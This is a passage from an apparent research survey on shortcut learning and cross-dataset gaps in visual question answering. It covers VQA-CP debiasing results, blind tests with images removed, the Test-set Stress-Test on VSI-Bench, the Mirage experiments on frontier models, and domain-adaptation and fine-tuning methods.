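| RUBi | +4.5 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −6.4 |
| LMH | +12.3 | +0.4 | −1.0 | −9.9 |
| LMH with CSS | +19.2 | +0.5 | | |
| RandImg | +15.6 | +0.5 | | |
| SSL | +16.0 | | −1.2 | |

The base model is UpDn except for RUBi on VQA-VS, and the LMH figure for GQA-OOD is for a version without one of its training penalties. None of the large gains on VQA-CP carries over to another test, partly because VQA-CP's training data make the prior unusually strong, so suppressing it helps more there. Suppression can also lower accuracy on other tests. When Si and colleagues strengthened it in another method, LPF, accuracy rose from 52.07 to 55.67 on VQA-CP but fell from 45.03 to 43.31 on VQA-VS.

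Choosing models on the test set also inflates results. On VQA-VS, SSL scored slightly higher than UpDn (47.32 against 47.08) when Si and colleagues used the shifted test questions to select the best version of each model. SSL scored lower (45.62 against 46.80) when they used ordinary validation questions instead.

LXMERT, which has no special defense against shortcuts, beat every other model on all nine VQA-VS tests, probably because it was pretrained on images and text. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) raised its VQA-CP score by 10 points, without any method for reducing bias, by training it on variants of the questions with altered word sequences.

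### What each kind of test can detect

A rebuilt test can link a drop in accuracy to a cause, which a second dataset can't. ALBEF lost 22.5 points between VQA v2 and VQA-CP, and on VQA v2 it scored 21.8 points lower when trained on GQA than when trained on VQA v2. The second drop could come from missing answers, unfamiliar wording or different conventions. But in VQA-CP, the same annotators supplied the training and test answers, and nearly all of the photographs are familiar, so most of the drop must come from the changed answer frequencies.

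But a rebuilt test covers only shortcuts that someone has already thought of. VQA-CP would not reveal that a model relies on rackets to recognize tennis, or that it fails on the blurred photographs in VizWiz. Researchers who know what has changed can also design a method for that change alone. Agrawal and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason for testing on whole datasets, which they consider closer to what a system would face in use. A second dataset is harder to exploit in this way, though researchers could still tune a model to it by using its test questions for model selection.

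Using rebuilt tests also requires knowing what data a model has trained on. Dancette and colleagues did not test ViLBERT on VQA-CP because the model had already trained on other data. The problem is worse for any newer model trained on VQA v2, because its training data includes many of VQA-CP's test questions and their answers. GQA-OOD and VQA-CE don't require retraining, but they define rare answers and misleading rules by the statistics of a single dataset. An answer that is rare in GQA may be common in a current model's much larger training data.

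## Tests with the image removed

A blind test removes the image but keeps the questions, whereas rebuilt test sets change which questions a model gets. The question-only baselines of 2015 and 2017 were tested this way, without images.

Blind scores can help interpret a cross-dataset gap. If training on the test's own dataset improves a model without the image almost as much as a model with it, most of that gain was available without vision. The 2016 experiments by Jabri and colleagues fit this pattern, since their gap on Visual7W was even larger for the network without the image than for the one with all the inputs.

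### General knowledge and regularities of one benchmark

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer correctly without seeing the image or video. The first is general knowledge. A language model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" fairly well because refrigerators are all about the same height. The second is a pattern specific to one benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgments in images, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one.

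Only regularities in a benchmark's questions should add much to a cross-dataset gap, because they mostly help a model that has trained on similar questions. General knowledge helps a model on any dataset, whichever one it trained on, so it raises both scores that the gap compares.

Early attempts to clean up benchmarks for vision-language models focused on removing questions the models could already answer without the image. MMStar, which Lin Chen and colleagues released in 2024, is the best known. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) gives an example of the questions it was meant to exclude: "Which model achieves the best ImageNet accuracy?" A language model can answer "SoftMoE" from memory without seeing the image. Chen's team took candidate questions from six existing benchmarks, dropped those that language models answered correctly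 without the image, and picked the final 1,500 by hand. This kind of filter removes only questions that the models used for filtering can already answer. It doesn't show what a model could learn from the questions that remain.

### Training a text-only model on the test set

Brown and colleagues devised the Test-set Stress-Test to measure what a model could learn from a benchmark's text alone. They split the test questions at random into five parts and train Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of them. The trained model then answers the questions in the fifth part. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question gets a score from a model that didn't train on it.

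On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Close numerical answers earn partial credit. The table compares these scores with the same model's scores before any training. Brown and colleagues calculated the changes from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
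| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, consist mostly of questions that software generated from templates. MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects, gained almost nothing. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so its blind success probably comes from general knowledge. Scores for LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that comes in three sizes, also suggest this. Its blind score on MMMU rises with the size of its language model, while its blind score on VSI-Bench hardly changes.

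The MMMU result is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. When Brown and colleagues counted how often the model's top choice was correct, training on MMMU raised the score by 5.4 points. They tested on only 847 of its multiple-choice questions, compared with 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, so the model had much less to learn from. They accept that a small gain is only a lower limit, because a stronger text-only model might gain more.

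Comparing MMStar and VSI-Bench shows what the method adds to an ordinary blind test. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, close to guessing and to its 24.2 on MMStar, so an ordinary blind test would have made the two benchmarks look about equally resistant to shortcuts. After training, it scored 39.1 on VSI-Bench and 29.5 on MMStar.

Some of the gain on VSI-Bench could have come from questions about the same scene being in both the training and held-out parts. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part, the gain was still 17.0 points, so most of it must come from patterns that hold across scenes.

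Brown and colleagues exposed one of these patterns with a simpler model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained it on features such as the type of object and the average size of that type in the training questions. On questions about an object's size, it scored 61.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for a baseline that used the most frequent answers, and it relied almost entirely on the average size. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 centimeters along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 centimeters, so the average is nearly always a good answer. Dishwashers are much the same size outside the benchmark too, which makes the two sources of blind success hard to separate here.

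### Gains that a blind model shares

A model can learn these patterns without access to the test questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes. They fine-tuned the video-input model LLaVA-Video-7B on these questions and tested it with and without the video, on both the original benchmark and a reduced version, VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
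|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

The 20.4-point gain on the original benchmark resembles a cross-dataset gap because it compares a model trained only on other data with one also fine-tuned on questions from the same generator as the test. Without the video, the gain is 18.8 points, 92 percent as large. The fine-tuned model scored 8 points higher without the video than the original model did with it.

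Better vision may have contributed more than the remaining 1.6 points. Fine-tuning may have taught the model both to guess "2" and to count chairs more accurately, and on many questions either skill would give the right answer. The blind gain shows how much the model could have gained without vision, which may be more than it actually gained that way.

To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, such as those about objects close to the average size for their type. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the increase depends on which questions are removed.

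The difference also grew for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For the other five models tested, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Most of them started with much lower blind scores, which therefore had less room to fall.

On the reduced set, the blind gain is still two thirds of the gain with video, so the set still contains many regularities. The filters may also have created new ones. If most of the remaining objects are unusually large or small for their type, a model could learn to avoid guessing the average size, much as models for VQA-CP learned to prefer rare answers. Brown and colleagues did not check for this by running the Stress-Test on the reduced set. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones.

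### Frontier models without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested some of the most capable models of late 2025 without images. They first wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist. On average, the models described such images without any sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas plate, "BYR 3342". Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage, to distinguish it from hallucinated details in an image that the model was given.

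They then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). For each model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent and were highest for the medical ones.

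This ratio gives credit for guessing. All the VQA-RAD questions in the test are yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70 percent with images would keep about 71 percent of its accuracy by flipping a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

share kept = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

For a small model with 3 billion parameters, the uncorrected shares on two other benchmarks were almost the same, at 83 percent on BLINK and 85 percent on MathVerse. The corrected shares were 27 percent on BLINK and 66 percent on MathVerse.

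Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table converts these counts to percentages. Each cell gives accuracy without images, then with them.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 / 68.0 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 44.9 / 63.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 43.8 / 61.5 |
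| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 / 81.0 | 37.9 / 77.8 | 32.1 / 68.8 |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 63 percent of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, or 45 percent after correction for chance on the four-option questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest scores without images and the highest with them. Images added 36 to 40 points to its accuracy, but only 17 to 19 points to that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better use of images would explain the larger gain, although Gemini 3 Pro may also have declined to answer more often without them.

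These figures also contradict one of the study's main claims, that blind accuracy was higher than the gain from adding the images for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 percent blind, and the images added 36.7 points. The gain also exceeded blind accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM, by a smaller margin. The counts may come from a separate run.

### How the prompt changes a blind score

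Without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM more accurately when it was told which dataset they came from. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have learned the patterns of public benchmarks from their training data, which may include leaked test questions. All six prompts in the main experiment named the dataset, so this effect probably contributed to the 70 to 80 percent figure.

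Telling a model that the image is missing also affects its accuracy. In the main experiment, the prompts referred to an image that wasn't there. When Asadi and colleagues instead told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the original prompt gave higher accuracy in 23 of the 30 subjects.

Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if it had an image can draw on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the new prompt also told the model to explain its answer, so the experiment changed two things at once. Whatever the cause, blind tests that ask for a guess may underestimate how many questions a model can answer correctly without images.

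### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

The models' training data is secret, so it's hard to tell whether their success without images comes from knowledge, leaked questions or learned patterns. Asadi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the training questions, without the images. On the held-out test questions, the model outscored all the frontier models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent.

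A model this small surely has less medical knowledge than the frontier models, so its advantage must come from patterns in ReXVQA's questions. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because its base model was released about nine months before the benchmark. The result is much stronger than the one on VQA v1, where a blind network beat people who also lacked the image, because the people in the ReXVQA comparison had the X-rays.

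The comparison is uneven because the radiologists had not studied thousands of ReXVQA questions, and the frontier models may not have either. It shows that learning the patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers leads to a higher score than being able to read an X-ray. A vision-language model that trained on ReXVQA and scored well on it might therefore have learned very little about X-rays.

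### Results for later models

None of the four models in the main experiment is among the strongest today, but other teams have run blind tests on newer ones. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, collected 286 questions with images from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. They marked 140 of these as image-dominant, meaning the text alone gives little clinical information. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports results for 28 models, each tested on 1,116 scientific questions. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about things people can infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones.

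| Test | Model | With images | Blind | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish exams, all questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.0 | 67.8 | 86% |
| Polish exams, image-dominant | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 | 54.3 | 74% |
| Science Edge Evaluation | Average of 28 models | 35.5 | 21.0 | 59% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 6.6 | 12% |

Newer models can still score high without the image, but their scores depend heavily on the benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions from ten datasets and found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one dataset and 77.3 on another.

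Answer options probably explain part of the difference. The questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense have no answer options, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a list. GPT-6 Astra answered 4 of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts without the image, and its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers.

In the Polish exams, the answer options can reveal the answer. One question includes a scan of a head injury and asks which of five statements about it is false. Four of the statements describe bleeding between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain, and the fifth describes bleeding beneath that membrane. Anyone with the medical knowledge to tell the two conditions apart can pick the odd one out without looking at the scan.

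### Removing the question instead

A blind test can't detect shortcuts that involve the image. To look for these, Zhang, Li and Fernando removed the question and kept the image and the answer options. They tested five small open models, including two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 51.57 percent without the question and 61.11 percent with it.

Easy-options bias has been attributed to wrong options that have nothing to do with the picture. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, was right 42.1 percent of the time when it picked the option that best matched the image. Chao and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in Visual7W, where the people who wrote the wrong options had not seen the photographs.

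Removing one shortcut from a benchmark can leave others. MMStar's makers filtered out questions that models could answer without the image, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 40.00 percent without the question, compared with 62.53 percent with all the inputs and about 25 percent for guessing.

Zhang, Li and Fernando also report that, for 78.60 percent of MMStar's questions, at least one of the five models chose the correct answer without seeing the question. This is only slightly above the 76 percent (1 − 0.75⁵) expected if five models guessed independently among four options. All five were right on 13.66 percent of the questions, which is better evidence of bias because independent guessing would achieve this on only 0.1 percent.

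One remedy used one model to describe the picture and another to write 128 wrong answers that would fit the description. Software then sorted these answers into four groups and kept the one from each group that CLIP matched most closely to the picture. On NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about videos, the new options lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy without the question from 62.31 to 25.58 percent (random guessing would score 20 percent). With the question, its accuracy fell from 79.56 to 50.36 percent.

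Seeing the question therefore raised accuracy by 25 points instead of 17, which suggests that the new options make the question matter more. But the researchers did not have people take the new test. An option added as a wrong answer because it fits the picture may sometimes be correct, and accuracy would then fall because correct answers were marked wrong.

### Whether a model looks when it doesn't need to

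The main objection to blind tests is that a model may use the image even when it could have answered without it. A person asked about the color of a banana in a photograph could guess "yellow" but would normally look. A model could score 80 percent with images and 60 percent without them whether it used the image for every question or answered most questions from the text alone and used the image only when it had to. Asadi and colleagues accept this objection and say they don't claim that models never use images.

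Their own remedy for blind success runs into this problem. They remove every question that at least one of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image, which left only 23 to 26 percent of the questions in three benchmarks. This discards many questions that a model might have answered by looking, and many that a model got right by luck. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61.0 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Independent guessing by five models would have flagged 69.9 percent. (One of the five usually gave no answer at all, which lowers the real figure.)

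One result of this filtering does suggest that models neglect the image. GPT-5.1 had answered all of the remaining MicroVQA questions incorrectly without the images. With the images, it scored 15.4 percent on them, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. It would score below chance if it often repeated its earlier wrong answers, although unusually misleading options could have the same effect.

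There is also a theoretical reason to expect neglect. Ahmed and colleagues show that a model which ignores images can come close to the best possible training loss. Its extra loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or the question and the image V. Suppose the image always settles the answer to a yes/no question. If the two answers are equally common, the image is worth 1 bit. If 95 percent of the answers are "yes", it is worth only 0.29 bits, so training gives the model much less reason to look. It still gives some reason, however, and the result doesn't show what any particular model learned.

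A low score without the image doesn't prove that a model uses the image when it has one. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. On MMStar, the training cut the share of these cases in which the model still answered from 38.0 to 5.2 percent, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original. A model trained this way could still rely on the question whenever an image is present.

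Pairing each question with two images that require opposite answers avoids much of this uncertainty. VQA v2 used a looser version of this design. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a model that gives the same answer to both images gets exactly one right, so a model that ignores the images always scores 50 percent. With the images, Qwen3 scored 31.5 points above its blind score and GPT-4.1 mini 29.7, so both must have used them. LLaVA scored only 3.7 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But this design tests only questions that require the image, so it doesn't show whether a model also uses the image when the text makes one answer much more likely.

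### Reading a model's internal activations

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this by examining what happens inside a model when it has the image. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. A probe that could distinguish answers based on the image from answers that ignore it would answer the objection directly.

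Training a probe requires examples with known labels, and nobody knows which answers a model gave without relying on the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore labeled responses with rules that compare what the model wrote with and without the image. They labeled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words, with a similarity above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. They labeled it as not mirage-like if the model responded without the image that it couldn't answer or was unsure. They left out all other cases.

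GPT-4o mini reworded each question four times. The probes were then trained on pairs in which different wordings of one question about the same image led to different labels, to stop them from relying on the question's topic. A simple text classifier trained on the words in the responses serves as a comparison. The table gives the accuracy of each on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50 percent.

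| Model | Benchmark | Training examples available | Probe | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 98 | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 48 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 18 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2 | 45.5 |

The probes did better than the word classifier, so the activations seem to contain information that individual words and word pairs do not. But the classifier is basic, and a stronger one might have closed the gap. Some of the samples are also tiny.

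The labels are a more serious problem because they assume what the objection disputes. Suppose a model uses an X-ray to correctly report no fracture, then gives the same answer in much the same words without the X-ray. The rules label the first answer as mirage-like even though the model used the image. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the image, which a blind test already measures.

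Another type of probe reached 97.4 percent on VQA-RAD, but it used the difference between the activations with and without the image. The activations covered the model's response as well as the question, and the labels came from comparing the same two responses. The probe may therefore have done little more than detect whether the responses were similar.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They base this on the higher probe accuracy for VQA-RAD, where adding the question lowered the probability Ovis gave the correct answer. VQA-RAD also differs from the other two benchmarks in format and subject matter, so other explanations are possible.

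In *To See or To Please* (2026), Ben-Levi and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish a blank image from a real one at least 99 percent of the time in all nine models they tested. The models' activations therefore contain information about whether there is a picture, but a probe can't show whether that information affects the answer, which is a general limit of the method. Testing this would require changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes, which they leave to future work.

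## Attempts to make models carry over to new datasets

Attempts to close the cross-dataset gap can also help explain it. If researchers remove one difference between two datasets and the gap shrinks, that difference probably contributed to it. If the gap does not shrink, the result is harder to interpret, because the attempt may not have removed the difference.

### Making one dataset's text resemble another's

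In 2018, Chao and colleagues measured the gaps between VQA v1 and Visual7W and tried to close them. They left the trained network unchanged and adjusted the new dataset's questions and answers to more closely resemble those the network had trained on.

A small added network, g, adjusts the averaged word vectors of the questions, and another, a, adjusts those of the answers. A classifier like the one in the dataset-guessing experiment is trained to distinguish the adjusted vectors from those of the original network's training text, while g and a are trained to make it misclassify them.

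Fooling the classifier isn't enough, because g could turn a question about color into something that looks like a typical question about place. Chao and colleagues therefore added a second goal, which is to keep the correct answers likely. They used a blind network trained on the first dataset, which gives the probability p that an option c is the correct answer to a question q. The loss for each option is

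ℓ(q, c) = −log p(g(q), a(c)) if c is correct, and −log(1 − p(g(q), a(c))) if c is a decoy.

A correct answer with a probability of 0.8 adds only 0.22 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training minimizes

D + λ × Σ ℓ(q, c),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of text, which the classifier approximates, and λ sets the weight of the second goal.

The method uses text from the new dataset's training questions but not the pairings between those questions and their images. The table gives accuracy on Visual7W for a network trained on VQA v1 without its yes/no questions.

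| Visual7W text used for the adjustment | Original decoys | Rebuilt decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 46.1 |
| Questions | 53.6 | 46.2 |
| Correct answers | 54.5 | 47.6 |
| Correct answers and decoys | 55.7 | 47.6 |
| Questions and correct answers | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| Questions, correct answers and decoys | 58.5 | 49.3 |
| Network trained on Visual7W | 65.7 | 52.0 |

Adjusting all the text closed 41 percent of the gap with the original decoys and 54 percent with the rebuilt ones. Adjusting only the questions closed almost none of it, and adjusting only the correct answers helped a little. Chao and colleagues take this as a sign that mismatched answers hurt transfer more than mismatched questions.

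With the original decoys, much of the gain came from learning about the wrong answers. Adding these decoys to the questions and correct answers raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while adding the rebuilt decoys, which reveal much less about the correct answer, raised it by 0.9. The blind network trained on Visual7W's questions and original options scored 58.2. The adapted network, which had learned from the same text and could also see the photographs, scored only slightly higher, at 58.5.

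The adapted network compares better with the blind one on the rebuilt decoys, scoring 49.3 against 37.8. But it scored 46.1 before adaptation, so most of its advantage came from what it had learned on VQA.

The improvement also varied by question type. Accuracy on "When" questions, which are rare in VQA, rose from 41.8 to 63.4 percent with the original decoys, while other question types improved by 1 to 5 points. This supports the idea that unfamiliar question and answer types had caused part of the gap.

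The method needs little text. With the rebuilt decoys, it scored 49.1 using one sixteenth of Visual7W's training text and 49.3 using all of it. Fine-tuning the network on the same sixteenth, with the photographs included, gave 48.3. With the original decoys, however, fine-tuning scored 60.1 and the method 58.2.

Across the five datasets, the method helped most when COCO-QA was the training or test set. For example, the network trained on VQA v1 improved from 59.0 to 64.7 on COCO-QA, still below the 75.8 scored by one trained on COCO-QA. COCO-QA's questions were written by software and differ most in style from the others, so there was more for the text adjustment to correct. The method produced no gain between VQA v1 and VQA v2, whose questions are nearly the same.

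### Making the images harder to tell apart

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model in real use would have no correct answers from the new dataset to learn from, so they use only its unlabeled images. Their method first extracts features from the images with a pretrained recognition network. It then trains a new feature extractor on images from both datasets. The new features should stay close to the original ones, so that they still describe the picture, but a classifier should be unable to tell from them which dataset an image came from.

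A gradient reversal layer makes the second goal possible. Training normally uses the classifier's error signal to adjust each part of a network so that the error falls. The layer flips the sign of that signal before it reaches the extractor, so the classifier learns to tell the datasets apart while the extractor learns to produce features that make this harder. After training the extractor, researchers train the VQA model on the first dataset using the new features.

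Zhang and colleagues trained in two stages because one-stage training was unstable. They had to repeat the one-stage training several times and discard the runs that collapsed.

They tested the method on the restyled CLEVR images, where only the look of the images can have caused the gap.

| Model trained on the original images | No adaptation | Two-stage method | Fine-tuned on 10% of restyled data | Trained on all restyled data |
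|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 59.7 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 95.9 |
| MAC | 62.6 | 65.2 | 82.1 | 88.6 |
| TbD | 36.3 | 41.3 | 84.2 | 95.3 |
| Relation Network | 44.8 | 47.2 | 77.1 | 91.4 |
| LXMERT | 58.0 | lower than 58.0 | 65.9 | 91.3 |

The method closed a quarter of the gap for NSCL and 5 to 10 percent of it for the next three models, but it made LXMERT worse. On restyled photographs, it raised MAC's accuracy from 41.0 to 42.8 on VQA v2 and from 37.3 to 38.5 on GQA, again closing about a quarter of the gap or less. A simpler one-stage method, which matches the averages and spreads of the features, did almost as well.

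A remedy can therefore fail even when it targets the right cause, which weakens the evidence from Chao and colleagues' question-only adjustment. The adjustment may have failed because question wording hardly mattered, or because shifting averaged word vectors is a poor way to correct for it.

Zhang and colleagues report only marginal gains on pairs of real datasets and give no figures. They had expected real datasets to be difficult because the answers also differ between them. For example, making VizWiz's photographs look like those in VQA v2 would not teach a model when to answer "unanswerable".

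### Writing training questions from captions

If a model fails because its training questions are too narrow, a broader set of questions should help. Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues (*All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions*, 2022) generated millions of questions from captions without using any human-written VQA questions.

Their procedure has three steps, which they illustrate with the caption "two bears are laying down on the ice". Software first picks out possible answers, such as "two", "bears", "laying down" and "on the ice". It also adds "yes" and "no", which rarely appear in captions. A language model then writes a question for each answer, such as "How many bears are laying on the ice?" for "two". Finally, a second language model answers the question from the caption alone, and the software discards the question if the two answers don't share enough words.

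Captions rarely mention what is absent, so to make questions with the answer "zero", the software takes a "How many" question generated from another caption and gives it the answer "zero" for the new image. Changpinyo and colleagues checked 200 of these questions and found the answer wrong for about 4.5 percent.

One attempt used 3.5 million training questions generated from COCO's human-written captions and 13.3 million from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of web images with accompanying text. In a sample, the image supported the answer in 87.3 percent of the COCO examples and 66.0 percent of the CC3M examples.

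A classification model trained on the COCO-based questions scored 60.0 on VQA v2, compared with 68.8 for the same model trained on VQA v2. It scored 51.3 on GQA, compared with 61.8 when trained on GQA. Training on the web-based questions worked nearly as well, with scores of 56.5 on VQA v2 and 49.9 on GQA, despite their different photographs and noisier text.

Accuracy depended heavily on the range of answers in the generated questions. When Changpinyo and colleagues generated only questions answered by nouns, from the same photographs and captions, accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 60.0 to 10.5 percent. Only 32 percent of VQA v2's questions have nouns as answers, so at least 28 of the original 60 points came from questions with other kinds of answer.

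The published web captions had their numbers removed, so they yielded few counting questions. Restoring the numbers raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 56.5 to 57.9.

However, the team was designing for known benchmarks, so it knew which kinds of answer to include. It also limited the model to 5,971 answers common in VQA v2, GQA and OK-VQA, although the training questions didn't come from those datasets.

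Changpinyo and colleagues also tested models across datasets, using 500 hand-checked questions from each generated dataset. In-dataset scores are in bold.

| Trained on | COCO-QA | VQA v2 | Generated from COCO | Generated from web captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA | **70.3** | 11.7 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| VQA v2 | 35.9 | **68.8** | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Generated from COCO | 55.9 | 60.0 | **72.6** | 56.8 |
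| Generated from web captions | 42.1 | 56.5 | 65.6 | **76.4** |

The model trained on questions generated from COCO captions has a gap of 8.8 points when tested on VQA v2, while the model trained on VQA v2 has a gap of 28.2 points when tested on the generated questions. Changpinyo and colleagues conclude that training on generated questions makes models more robust because these questions are more varied and cover more answers.

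Part of the asymmetry may come from answer wording. The generated answers are phrases taken from captions, so a model trained on VQA v2 could give a correct answer in different words. The two generated datasets also share a question-writing procedure, which helps explain why models trained on one do well on the other.

COCO-QA is a fairer comparison for the model trained on web captions, since none of that model's training images or captions came from COCO. The model still scored 42.1 on COCO-QA, compared with 35.9 for the model trained on VQA v2, which shares COCO-QA's photographs. This suggests that familiar photographs mattered less than a suitable range of questions and answers.

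### Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point

A modern vision-language model has learned a great deal before it is fine-tuned on a VQA dataset. Fine-tuning could erase some of that knowledge, creating a gap between the model's performance on that dataset and on others. If so, limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model should improve its performance on other datasets.

FRAMES-VQA, a 2025 benchmark, compares fine-tuning methods meant to help models carry over to new datasets. Huang and colleagues use each method to fine-tune PaliGemma on VQA v2, then test the model on nine other datasets, which they divide into "near" and "far". The near sets are IV-VQA and CV-VQA, which contain edited photographs; VQA-Rephrasings, which contains reworded questions; the test questions of VQA-CP and VQA-CE; and AdVQA, which contains questions that people wrote to make a model fail. The far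 sets, which differ from VQA v2 in both images and questions, are VizWiz, OK-VQA and TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image.

Huang and colleagues calculate their Mahalanobis distances from averaged activations in PaliGemma's last layer. For the image distance, they hide the question from the model and average over the image. For the question distance, they hide the image and average over the question. For the joint distance, they use both.

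They compared six methods. Plain fine-tuning places no limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. Linear probing trains only the last layer, and LP-FT does this first and then trains the rest. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. FTP keeps each layer within a set distance of its original weights, using the rule

new weights = w₀ + (w − w₀) / max(1, ‖w − w₀‖ / γ),

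where w₀ are the original weights, w the trained ones and γ the limit. If a layer has moved a distance of 5 and the limit is 2, the rule moves it back along the same line to a distance of 2. FTP learns the limits during training. SPD pulls a layer back only when the latest training step conflicts with the direction in which the layer has moved so far.

In these experiments, every method trains only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of all the model's weights.

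| Method | VQA v2 | Near sets, average | TextVQA | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.42 | 45.70 | 14.86 | 16.84 | 28.60 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.29 | 75.08 | 42.08 | 22.92 | 48.30 |
| Linear probing | 78.24 | 67.39 | 29.61 | 18.80 | 42.27 |
| LP-FT | 85.97 | 73.38 | 31.41 | 19.01 | 43.27 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.36 | 63.27 | 36.98 | 22.41 | 42.35 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 72.29 | 49.12 | 25.67 | 51.07 |
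| SPD | 87.39 | 75.88 | 43.56 | 23.05 | 50.11 |

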